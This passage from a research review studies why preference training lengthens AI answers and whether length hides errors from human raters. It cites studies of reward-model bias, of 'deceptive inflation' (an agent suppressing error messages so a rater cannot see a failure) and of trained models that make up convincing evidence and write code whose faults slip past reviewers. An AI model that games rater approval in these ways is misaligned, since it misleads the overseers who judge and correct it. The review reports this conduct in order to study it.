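| Share of the score gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, normal training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers after training were as short as those before it. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, the answer lengths overlapped more and the figure rose to 15%. On Stack, answers were already close to the maximum length, so they had less room to grow.

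For the last row of the table, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length. For WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so an answer of 78 tokens earned 0.5 and one of 156 tokens earned 1. AI judges liked the resulting models about as much as the normally trained ones.

These judges may favour length themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues also took the longest of eight answers from the starting model. These averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 after training for length alone, yet they won only 48% of comparisons. The researchers suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. Without the penalty, the trained model's win rate fell from 56%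 to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD. Rewarding length alone can therefore improve answers somewhat.

### How a slight preference grows

Singhal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the reward models. In the preference data, the longer answer was chosen only slightly more often than the shorter one (56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD). But when the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

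Changes to PPO, such as a stronger penalty for drifting or a direct penalty for length, slowed the growth in answer length, but in every run that trained successfully, answers still ended up longer than at the start. Changing the data could reverse the growth. On Stack, the researchers removed preference pairs until the preferred answer was equally likely to be shorter or longer. The language model's answers then averaged 148 tokens, 55 fewer than before training, and beat the normally trained model's in 57% of comparisons. The same fix failed on WebGPT, where the reward model was barely better than chance, and on RLCD, where it still strongly favoured longer answers.

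The researchers also tracked how confidently the reward models predicted each recorded choice. Confidence was low for most pairs. When it was high, the models usually favoured the longer answer, even when the recorded choice was the shorter one. Length seems to be an easy pattern to learn from data in which most choices are hard to predict.

Later work found that very little data can create such a preference. In *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a reward model trained on about 72,000 pairs of answers without lists chose answers with lists 51% of the time. Adding roughly 500 pairs (0.7%) in which the answer with a list always won raised this to 77.5%. These added preferences were much more consistent than those of real raters.

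A reward model can even favour something people mildly dislike. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, these features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. In the data used to train such reward models, when only one of two answers had jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54% of the time. The rewriting may have made the features more obvious to people than in the original data, which would exaggerate the difference.

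Training without a reward model can also make answers longer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on the recorded pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used conversations in which preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, and summaries in which the averages were 38 and 35. After DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long. The data may not be the only cause, because *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO's calculations are themselves sensitive to length.

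The problem persists in newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B against a reward model, both in the standard way and with the reward adjusted to favour shorter answers. With the adjusted reward, the model scored just as well but wrote significantly less, so some of the usual length wasn't needed for a high score.

### The mathematics of amplification

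Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can enlarge a small difference in reward. They study models that agree with users' false beliefs, but their result covers any behaviour that can be measured in an answer, including length. In an idealised version of training, the chance of each answer y changes according to

P(y after training) ∝ P(y before training) × exp(β × r(y)),

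where r(y) is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developers optimise for reward. For any behaviour g, it follows that

average g after − average g before = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers and Z is the average of exp(βr) over them. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur in answers with a high value of exp(βr).

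Suppose a model writes long answers half the time, and each long answer scores 0.2 points more than each short one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters prefer the long answer 55% of the time. If β is 1, the model will also write long answers 55% of the time after training. If β is 10, the same rater preference makes long answers exp(2), or about 7.4, times as common as short ones, which is 88% of the total.

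Long answers can also become more common even when they score worse on average, because under strong optimisation a few with very high scores can outweigh many mediocre ones. Those few may be excellent, or the reward model may have overrated them, and the formula does not distinguish between the two cases. A reward model that penalises length, like several that Fein and colleagues tested, should instead make answers shorter.

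### Longer wrong answers without a rater

Answers also often get longer when developers train models using automatic checks of mathematics or code, where there is no rater to mislead. Part of the reason may be how the training algorithm assigns credit and blame.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, analyse PPO. The reward arrives at the end of the answer, and PPO passes it back to earlier tokens, multiplying it by λ at each step. With the common setting of λ = 0.95, a token 14 places from the end gets about half as much credit or blame as the last one. The algorithm then averages over all T tokens. If its predictions of the reward stay near zero, the quantity it tries to minimise, called the loss, is roughly

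loss ≈ −reward / (T × (1 − λ)).

A wrong answer with a reward of −0.5 has a loss of 0.1 if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.01 if it is 1,000 tokens long. The penalty falls mainly on the last few dozen tokens, so averaging the loss over a longer answer makes it smaller. A right answer with a reward of +0.5 has a loss of −0.1 at 100 tokens and −0.01 at 1,000, so the shorter answer has the lower loss.

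The researchers tested this on four olympiad problems that their model could never solve, so every answer got the same reward of −0.5. The loss fell as answers got longer, but the formula always makes this happen, so the correlation doesn't show what caused the growth. Higher rewards for longer answers can't have caused it, though, because every answer got the same reward.

A different calculation applies to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many developers use for reasoning models. GRPO samples several answers to a question and gives each one an advantage:

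advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

GRPO divides an answer's advantage by the answer's length and applies the result to every token. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this penalizes long wrong answers less per token. With an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Among right answers, shorter ones are reinforced more strongly per token.

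Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer answer also has more tokens, so the total is −1 in both cases. They reach the same conclusion for a different reason. A negative advantage makes every token in the answer less likely, including the final one, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point. A positive advantage makes it more likely to stop there.

When Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the division by length, wrong answers became much shorter while accuracy stayed about the same. They also removed the division by the standard deviation, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Answers still grew somewhat longer as the model improved, which suggests that some of the extra reasoning was useful. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives further support by finding that models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than models trained only on right ones.

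The effect may be small early in training. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to school mathematics problems had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while right ones stayed at 212. GRPO can also shorten answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers to questions about audio shrank almost to nothing, apparently because the model could score well without writing out its reasoning. When the researchers also rewarded the reasoning, answers grew without limit unless a penalty limited their length.

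A wrong answer's length is not in itself evidence of obfuscation. Phi-4, a general-purpose model that Fatemi and colleagues tested, averaged 1,107 tokens when it got a competition mathematics problem wrong and 529 when it got one right. They found the same pattern in models trained with and without reinforcement learning, so the training algorithm can't be the only cause. Wrong answers can also be longer because the problems are harder or because the model gets stuck repeating text.

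The same arithmetic can apply when a reward model provides the scores. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the division by length in all five open-source PPO programs they examined. One was TRL, which Singhal and colleagues used, so the algorithm may have caused some of the growth in answer length in their 2023 experiments. It is very unlikely to have been the main cause on Stack, where changing only the data made answers shorter than before training.

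### When the rater sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct account of how training can mislead raters. In its model, a rater sees only part of what an AI agent does during a task, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever attempt seems better under that belief. With enough data, training finds the behaviour that looks best to the rater, which may not be the best behaviour.

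In one example, the agent has to install two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log. The second installation may fail, but the agent can add a short command that suppresses error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same with or without the command. If it fails, the command leaves nothing in the log about the second program, so the rater can't tell whether the agent hid an error or never tried to install it. A rater who thinks hidden errors are unlikely will prefer this log to one that shows an error. Suppressing errors then looks just as good when the installation succeeds and better when it fails, so training reinforces it.

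Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent looks better to the rater than it would with the truly best behaviour, and the rater overestimates it more. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the agent does worse work to avoid being underestimated. They compare the agent to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

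Their example of overjustification involves length. Some software installs silently when all goes well, but the agent can ask for a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points, a skipped one is worth 4, and having to read the long log takes away 2. The long log proves success, so it is worth 8. A silent log could mean either outcome, so it is worth 4 + 6p on average, where p is the rater's estimate of the chance that silence means success. If p is below two thirds, the rater prefers the long log, even if silence nearly always means success.

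The main theorem concerns cases where no behaviour both is best and looks best to the rater. It assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The best-looking behaviour must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. To see why, suppose the truly best behaviour is worth 10 but looks like 8, while the best-looking one is worth 7 but looks like 9. Apparent value minus true value rises from −2 to +2, which can happen only if the rater overestimates more or underestimates less. The theorem also covers DPO.

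A rater who doesn't finish a long answer also sees only part of it, so this model of partial observation seems to fit, although its examples are simple and use simulated raters. An error on a page that nobody reads is much like the suppressed error message. The long log is the opposite of obfuscation because it hides nothing and makes the rater's judgment more accurate, even though it wastes the rater's time. Answers can therefore grow longer because raters are too trusting or because they are too suspicious.

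Lang and colleagues add that raters who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves would judge it correctly on average. Deceptive inflation therefore depends on raters misjudging how often the agent hides things.

### Obfuscation without intent

The sellers and senders in the economic models choose complexity because they foresee its effect on a buyer or reviewer. Training can produce the same behavior without that foresight, because it reinforces whatever scores well.

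Shapira and colleagues' formula applies to buried mistakes. Suppose that 10% of a model's wrong answers bury the mistake by chance, and that burying it raises the score by 0.2 points because raters sometimes miss it. With β at 10, as before, that share rises to 45%. This can happen without the model or its developers knowing that the mistakes are there.

Selection differs from intent in two ways. In the formula, training can't increase a behaviour that the starting model never shows, whereas a seller can invent a new trick. A trained habit also reflects the raters who judged the training data, not the person reading the answer, so an expert and a beginner may get the same buried mistake, although a seller would treat them differently.

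It is also harder for a model to learn to write at length only when it is wrong than to do so all the time. The model would need some sign that it was wrong, and models have only partial information about that. The reward model may add to the difficulty. Even if raters prefer long answers only when they miss an error, the preference data will still favor long answers, and a reward model that can't spot the errors either may score all long answers higher. Training can then produce a model that is wordy about everything, including what it gets right, even though length helped only by hiding errors from raters.

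So the behaviour is strategic only in the sense that it is adapted to the raters' weaknesses and would have been different if they had caught more errors. Researchers can test this without determining what the model intended.

### How to tell the causes apart

The table compares what researchers should see if longer answers come from obfuscation, from raters or reward models using length as a proxy for quality, or from the training algorithm.

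| Test | Obfuscation | Length shortcut | Training algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| See which answers grow more complex during training | Mainly wrong answers with an error that a rater could have found | Right and wrong answers alike | Mainly wrong answers, whether or not a rater could have found the error |
| See where the added complexity sits | Often around the error | Anywhere | Anywhere, including repeated attempts and loops |
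| Mark every error for the raters, then retrain | Complexity falls | Longer answers still win when accuracy is equal | Little change |
| Remove the algorithm's length effects, then retrain | Little change | Little change | Wrong answers get shorter |

The first test is the most informative, because an error that no rater could find doesn't need hiding. Researchers could take wrong answers to equally hard questions and split them by whether a careful rater can find the error in the time allowed. If complexity grows mainly in the answers whose errors can be found, neither a general preference for longer answers nor the training algorithm explains it well. To work as obfuscation, the complexity must also make raters less likely to find those errors.

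A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the reward model may have learned a general preference for length from errors that raters missed. Marking the errors for raters and then retraining would help test this. If right answers also get shorter, the missed errors probably contributed to that preference.

The equal-length comparison by Singhal and colleagues shows that length earned reward but not why raters had rewarded it, so it can't distinguish obfuscation from a shortcut. Varying how suspicious raters are could distinguish obfuscation from overjustification, because trusting raters encourage hidden errors while suspicious raters encourage excessive proof.

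Penalising length is a poor test of whether long answers come from a shortcut or from strategic obfuscation, because training can exploit something else instead. When Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised length in *Reward Bias Substitution*, answers became shorter but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. A shortcut could move from length to confidence just as easily as obfuscation could.

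## Do longer or denser answers make people miss more errors?

Training can make answers longer for many reasons, but length works as obfuscation only if it makes people miss errors they would otherwise have caught. Few researchers have tested this directly by showing people right and wrong answers of different lengths and counting how many of the wrong ones they reject. Most experiments on long or detailed answers measure what people prefer, how confident they feel or whether they change their minds.

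Readers can prefer a longer answer and trust it more without being more likely to miss its errors. Suppose a chatbot wrongly says that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, then adds a page of supporting detail. A reader may prefer this answer to a shorter one, feel surer that it is right and worry less about drinking. But a reader who knows nothing about the medicine would have missed the error in a single sentence too, so the added detail didn't cause them to miss it. Similarly, the padded peer reviews got higher ratings, but nobody tested whether the padding made their flaws harder to see.

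*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) measured which of two AI responses people trusted more. One response drew on relevant sources, while the other covered only part of the topic or relied on the model's memory. The 21 participants trusted the better response more in only 84 of 300 comparisons, and often explained that the other one was clearer, more detailed or more practical. After the researchers added accurate notes about sources and missing topics, that number rose to 165. Detail can lead people to trust an answer more than they should. But the poorer responses weren't necessarily wrong, so the experiment can't show whether detail makes people miss errors.

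### Longer explanations raise confidence without improving judgment

Steyvers and colleagues came closer by varying length while keeping the answer the same. In this part of their study, 179 people each saw 40 answers from a language model and estimated how likely each one was to be right. The model explained every answer at three lengths. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Different people saw different versions of the same answer, and their confidence in it rose with each increase in length.

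The long explanations had about a hundred more words of reasoning than the nine-word versions, but they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones any better. The nine-word versions gave no clue about which answers were right, because the researchers had the model sound sure, somewhat sure or unsure whether or not the answer was correct. People who saw them could use only what they already knew about the question.

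The models' explanations conveyed less than their internal probabilities, which ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 75 to 78% of the time. This may be partly because models write odd explanations when told to sound sure or unsure. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored 59 to 60%, slightly better than those who saw the altered ones.

Greater confidence in all answers, right or wrong, would make people more lenient even if no errors were hidden, and the experiment's results are consistent with this explanation. But the experiment was a weak test of concealment because the participants knew so little about the questions. On the multiple-choice questions, they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they changed it, they were right only a third of the time.

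### The closest test of length and detection

No one seems to have put the same error into answers of different lengths and counted how often people caught it. The closest study, *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), asked 24 people, mostly professionals, whether GPT-5 had answered 15 critical-thinking questions correctly. Eight responses were right. The researchers made the other seven wrong by changing the final yes-or-no conclusion but not the reasoning. They then sorted the responses, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length.

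| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (detection rate) | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Margin of error | 13–42% | 36–71% | 17–49% |
| Right answers approved | 72% | 81% | 80% |
| Ability to tell them apart (d′) | −0.12 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

The last row is calculated from the others and gives the signal detection measure introduced earlier, where zero means guessing. With short responses, people approved wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. They did much better with medium responses, but lost most of that advantage with long ones.

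The results are weak evidence that some explanation helps people find errors and too much makes them harder to find. The margins of error overlap, and each question appeared at only one length. With seven wrong responses spread over three length groups, one or two unusually easy questions could have produced the middle group's higher detection rate. The longest response was only 150 words, which is short for a chatbot.

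The type of error matters too. The researchers changed only the conclusion, so each wrong response contradicted its own reasoning, and several participants noticed that a sound argument ended in the opposite conclusion. More reasoning makes such a contradiction easier to spot, if people read and remember it. Length might have a different effect when the mistake runs through the whole argument.

### Adding an explanation to a bare answer

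Larger experiments have compared answers with and without explanations. Adding an explanation makes an answer much longer, but it also changes the information readers can use to judge it.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers and an AI's response. They randomly varied whether the response was right, whether it included a one-paragraph explanation of up to 180 words, and whether it listed three sources. They counted how often people gave the same answer as the AI, which amounts to approving it.

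| Response | Wrong answers approved | Right answers approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 67.2% | −0.33 |
| With explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | −0.17 |
| With sources | 68.2% | 73.4% | 0.15 |
| With explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% | 0.10 |

Without sources, explanations made people approve more answers, both right and wrong. People were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones throughout, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which most people guess wrong. Explanations didn't make them worse at it, so the effect again looks like leniency.

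The results for answers with sources are more compatible with concealment. Sources alone cut approval of wrong answers by 10 points, but adding an explanation reversed most of that drop. Perhaps people who had an explanation to read felt less need to open the links. They clicked slightly less often on links in wrong answers when there was an explanation (22% versus 28%), though the overall effect of explanations on clicking could be due to chance. A long answer could therefore make people miss an error by drawing their attention away from the evidence against it, even if the answer is easy to read.

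Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, split 125 people who had finished high school into five groups of 25 to compare kinds of explanation. Each person judged whether eight AI answers to hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam were correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw one kind of explanation: the model's full reasoning trace (the text it produces while working towards an answer), a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

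| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers approved | Right answers approved | d′ | Share of approved answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 60.4% | 0.16 | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 54.0% | 75.0% | 0.57 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 51.0% | 66.0% | 0.39 | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 58.0% | 74.0% | 0.44 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% | 0.54 | 40.9% |

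The last column shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust. Unlike the false approval rate in the first column of figures, it also depends on how many right answers people approve. People who saw the full trace missed as many errors as people who saw only the answer, but their false trust was lower because they approved more right answers. By the paper's own definition, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation, yet Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments increase it. They suggest that people who saw only an answer knew too little to judge it.

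The false approval rates give little sign that more text hides errors. The trace did not change the rate. The rate was lowest with the arguments for and against, even though these could run to 500 words, twice the limit for the one-sided argument. However, each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so differences of up to about 14 points between groups could easily be chance.

Long traces are tiring to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that raw traces from DeepSeek R1, the model that Palod and colleagues used, demanded more mental effort and caused more frustration than summaries or explanations written afterwards. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for mistakes in long traces said they felt overloaded and asked for shorter formats that highlighted the key assumptions. So length makes checking take more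 effort, as the economic models assume. Perhaps it didn't increase false approval in Palod and colleagues' study because most participants couldn't have checked the answers in any format.

Feeling that one has understood an explanation is also a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Participants approved 87% of answers when they said the trace had helped them see how the model reached its answer, and 36% when they said it hadn't. They judged 56% of answers correctly in the first case and 67% in the second. Overconfident players in the laboratory disclosure games similarly trusted their own sums too much.

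### How much of the explanation do people read?

In the earlier example of a rater with four minutes to spend, length gave an answer an advantage only if the rater spent less time on each word. There is some evidence that people do read this way. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that the vast majority of participants didn't read every explanation in detail. Most missed an instruction hidden in an explanation to test their attention, although the researchers later decided they had hidden it too well.

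Kim and colleagues' timings also suggest this. Most people take more than half a minute to read 150 words, but adding an explanation lengthened the average task by only about 10 seconds when the answer was wrong and about 2 seconds when it was right. People may have read more than these figures imply, because those without an explanation were far more likely to write a follow-up question, which also took time.

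People who skim a long answer are more likely to miss an error in the middle of it, but much of the extra text can't mislead them because they never read it. To separate these effects, researchers would have to record which sentences people read and compare errors in the parts they skip with errors in the parts they read.

### Wrong answers that became harder to catch after training

Wen and colleagues directly measured how well people caught errors. They compared answers from the same model before and after training on feedback, but didn't vary length. In a reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. They saw the model's argument for its answer and could consult the passage, which would have taken around 15 minutes to read in full. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a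 program and could run their own tests on it.

The table gives the false approval rate for questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so correctness stayed fixed even though the answers changed.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
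| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the abstract are in percentage points. In relative terms, both rates rose by about 60%. Accuracy barely improved, so the model had mainly become better at appearing correct.

Besides becoming more lenient, the readers probably became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the reward based on similar arguments, their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. About half of the answers were right, so leniency alone would have left the error rate roughly unchanged.

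The paper's main text describes changes in argument and readability but doesn't compare the lengths of the answers. Before training, the model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when arguing for wrong answers. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, with subtler logical gaps and more convincing invented evidence. In one argument, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a reader cited them as a reason to agree.

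Programs became harder to read after training. The wrong ones had fewer helper functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) and more complicated branches and loops. The students could no longer follow the logic easily, so they relied on tests, and the faulty programs often passed all of them. In one example, the program written after training passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the one written before, but it passed every test the student wrote. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the errors they missed.

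These programs are the best evidence that complexity in some form can hide errors from people trying to find them. But the errors had changed too. Training rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, which favours errors that simple tests don't reveal. Researchers could separate the two effects by rewriting the faulty programs in a readable style, without fixing the errors, and seeing whether students caught more of them.

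### A dispute over the training set-up

Other researchers later examined the code behind this experiment and argued that its design strongly encouraged misleading answers. In the reading task, the training software cut the passages so short that roughly 87% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model had no access to the passage. The language model could rarely work out the right answer and wasn't reliably rewarded for giving it, so it could improve its score mainly by sounding convincing.

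The critics reran the reading task with the reward based on general chatbot preferences, this time using the full passages, a newer language model and different instructions. Accuracy rose to about 70% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had slipped as the reward rose. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. The critics didn't repeat the human judgments or rerun the other two settings.

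For programming, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest the token limit may have pushed the model to write denser code. If so, the programs became harder to read partly because they had to be short, which is a reason not to use length as a measure of complexity.

The original researchers replied that the reward model's blind spots were deliberate, since real raters with little time can't check every answer against a long document. They added that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts too. They also said they had never told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

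The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training misleads raters to this extent. It matters less for what people can detect, because the raters missed more of the errors in the model's later answers, whatever led the model to write them.

### Does a dense message hide its errors or simply persuade?

The largest experiments on density measured persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 people in the UK took part in experiments in which language models tried to change people's minds about a political issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured how far people's agreement with a statement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people no model had tried to persuade.

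Models were most persuasive when instructed to focus on facts and evidence. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. Among models that AI companies had already trained for conversation, it accounted for 75%. Because the study counted claims per conversation, these figures can't distinguish dense messages from long ones.

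Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. When instructed to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. That is nine or ten false claims per conversation instead of about two. If people caught half of the false claims in both cases, about five would get through instead of one, so a dense message can leave someone with more false beliefs even if each error is just as easy to spot.

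The false claims don't seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that conversations with more false ones persuaded people more. When they told one model to make things up, its share of false claims rose by 2.5 points, but it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts.

So people apparently responded to the amount of evidence, which came with errors. Many of the errors probably went unnoticed, because if people had caught them, the least accurate instructions would likely have lost their advantage. But the researchers never asked people which claims they believed, and someone who doesn't follow housing policy might miss a false figure just as easily if it were the only figure in the message. To test whether density hides errors, researchers would need to show some people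 a false claim among two true ones and others the same claim among twenty, then ask everyone whether it is true.

### When detail exposes errors

More detail can also make an error easier to find, because it gives the reader more to check. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested this with questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. When the AI's answer was wrong, people still got the question right 27.5% of the time if they saw only the answer, and 47.5% of the time if they also saw an explanation written by a language model. Explanations also raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, so they didn't simply make people more suspicious.

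This is the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found for wrong answers, perhaps because the questions were different. An LSAT question contains most of the information needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check the explanation against the text and find errors in its logic. Kim and colleagues asked about obscure facts, and a reader who doesn't know them can judge only whether the explanation sounds plausible.

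Explanations sometimes revealed the error. One wrong response contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its own population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves like this. People approved the answers with self-contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations and about 73% for wrong answers with no explanation.

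The contradictions arose by accident in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have made people doubtful. Most people still approved an answer even though its own figures disproved it. Kim and colleagues expected that most readers could notice the contradictions, because the responses were short and needed no special knowledge, but they warn that the same contradictions might have little effect in a long, technical answer. In that case, the answer's length would help conceal the error. Their materials would make a good test of this, because researchers could keep the two population figures and add true sentences about South America between them.

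The format of an answer also affects how well people find its errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. The researchers inserted a single error into some of the solutions. People preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led them to report more errors in correct solutions.

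Most solutions had about four steps, so the experiment shows little about length. But it does show that people can prefer one format and catch more errors in another. Training on their preferences would favour formats in which they miss more errors, even though they had noticed nothing wrong.

### A decisive experiment

To test whether length hides errors, researchers need pairs of right and wrong answers that differ in only one claim, and they need to lengthen both answers in the same way. The example of Schrödinger's cat would work, with "superposition" in the right answer and "entanglement" in the wrong one. Each would have a one-sentence version and three long versions of equal length:

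- Padding repeats the same points in other words.
- Unrelated detail adds true claims that don't help with the error, such as where Schrödinger was born.
- Relevant detail adds true claims that could expose the error, such as definitions of superposition and entanglement.

The table shows how the detection rate should change from the short version under three accounts, more than one of which could be true.

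| Long version | Length itself hides errors | Extra claims hide errors | Relevant detail exposes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Falls | No change | No change |
| Unrelated detail | Falls | Falls | No change |
| Relevant detail | Falls | Falls | Rises |

Comparing the padded answer with the short one isolates the effect of length. Comparing the answer containing unrelated detail with the padded one shows whether extra claims matter, and comparing relevant detail with unrelated detail shows whether relevant facts help. Friedman and colleagues propose a follow-up that would give the same information in about 50, 100 and 150 words, which would test the effect of padding but not of density or useful detail.

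People should see only one version of each question. They should say whether the answer is right, point to the error if they think there is one, and rate their confidence. Pointing to the error matters because someone can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. The researchers should vary where the error appears, since people may skim the middle. They should also choose errors that people catch in the short version about 60% of the time, which avoids the problem in Steyvers and colleagues' study. Some of the errors should be mistakes that models made themselves, because planted errors may be easier to spot.

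The experiment should also vary how much time participants have. Half could get one minute per answer, like a hurried rater, while the other half could take as long as they liked and earn a bonus for accuracy. If long answers make only the hurried group miss more errors, limited time is the likely cause, and giving raters more time should help.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the one by Friedman and colleagues, which had 168 judgments of wrong answers across all three lengths. If people reject 60% of wrong answers in the short version and 50% in a long one, while approving 80% of right answers in both, researchers would need about 900 judgments of wrong answers and 900 of right ones for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the resulting drop in d′. Four versions would take 7,200 judgments, or 300 people judging 24 answers each, and testing the two time limits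 separately would double that. The number needed would be somewhat higher in practice, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

If people catch fewer errors in longer answers, that would show that length hides errors, but not that raters prefer long answers for this reason. To test that, researchers should ask a separate group to choose between short and long versions of the same wrong answer, after telling half the group about the error. If only the people who weren't told favor the long version, they favor it because it hides the error. If both halves choose it equally often, the preference has some other cause.

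## What does length-controlled evaluation measure?

Developers usually compare chatbots by how often people or AI judges prefer their answers, without counting errors that readers miss. A model can often win more of these comparisons by writing longer answers, so several public rankings correct for length. The corrected figure estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's.

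The best-known correction for length was made to AlpacaEval, a test with 805 instructions like those people type into a chatbot. An AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each of a model's responses with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the model's response is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. AlpacaEval's creators did not correct for length at first, because people in their data also favoured longer answers. But once the test became a public leaderboard, models could exploit the AI judge's preference for length in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

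### Taking length out of a win rate

They first fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from three terms, for the model, the length of its answer and the instruction:

P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(a + φ × tanh(d/s) + c × γ),

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. The letters stand for the following:

- a is the model's general advantage over the baseline.
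- d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences.
- φ is how strongly the model's chance of winning rises with length.
- γ is how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and c is how much that matters when the baseline faces this model.

The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length has less effect. It equals 0.76 when the answer is one standard deviation longer, 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three.

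The second step sets the length term to zero and averages over the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(a + c × γ).

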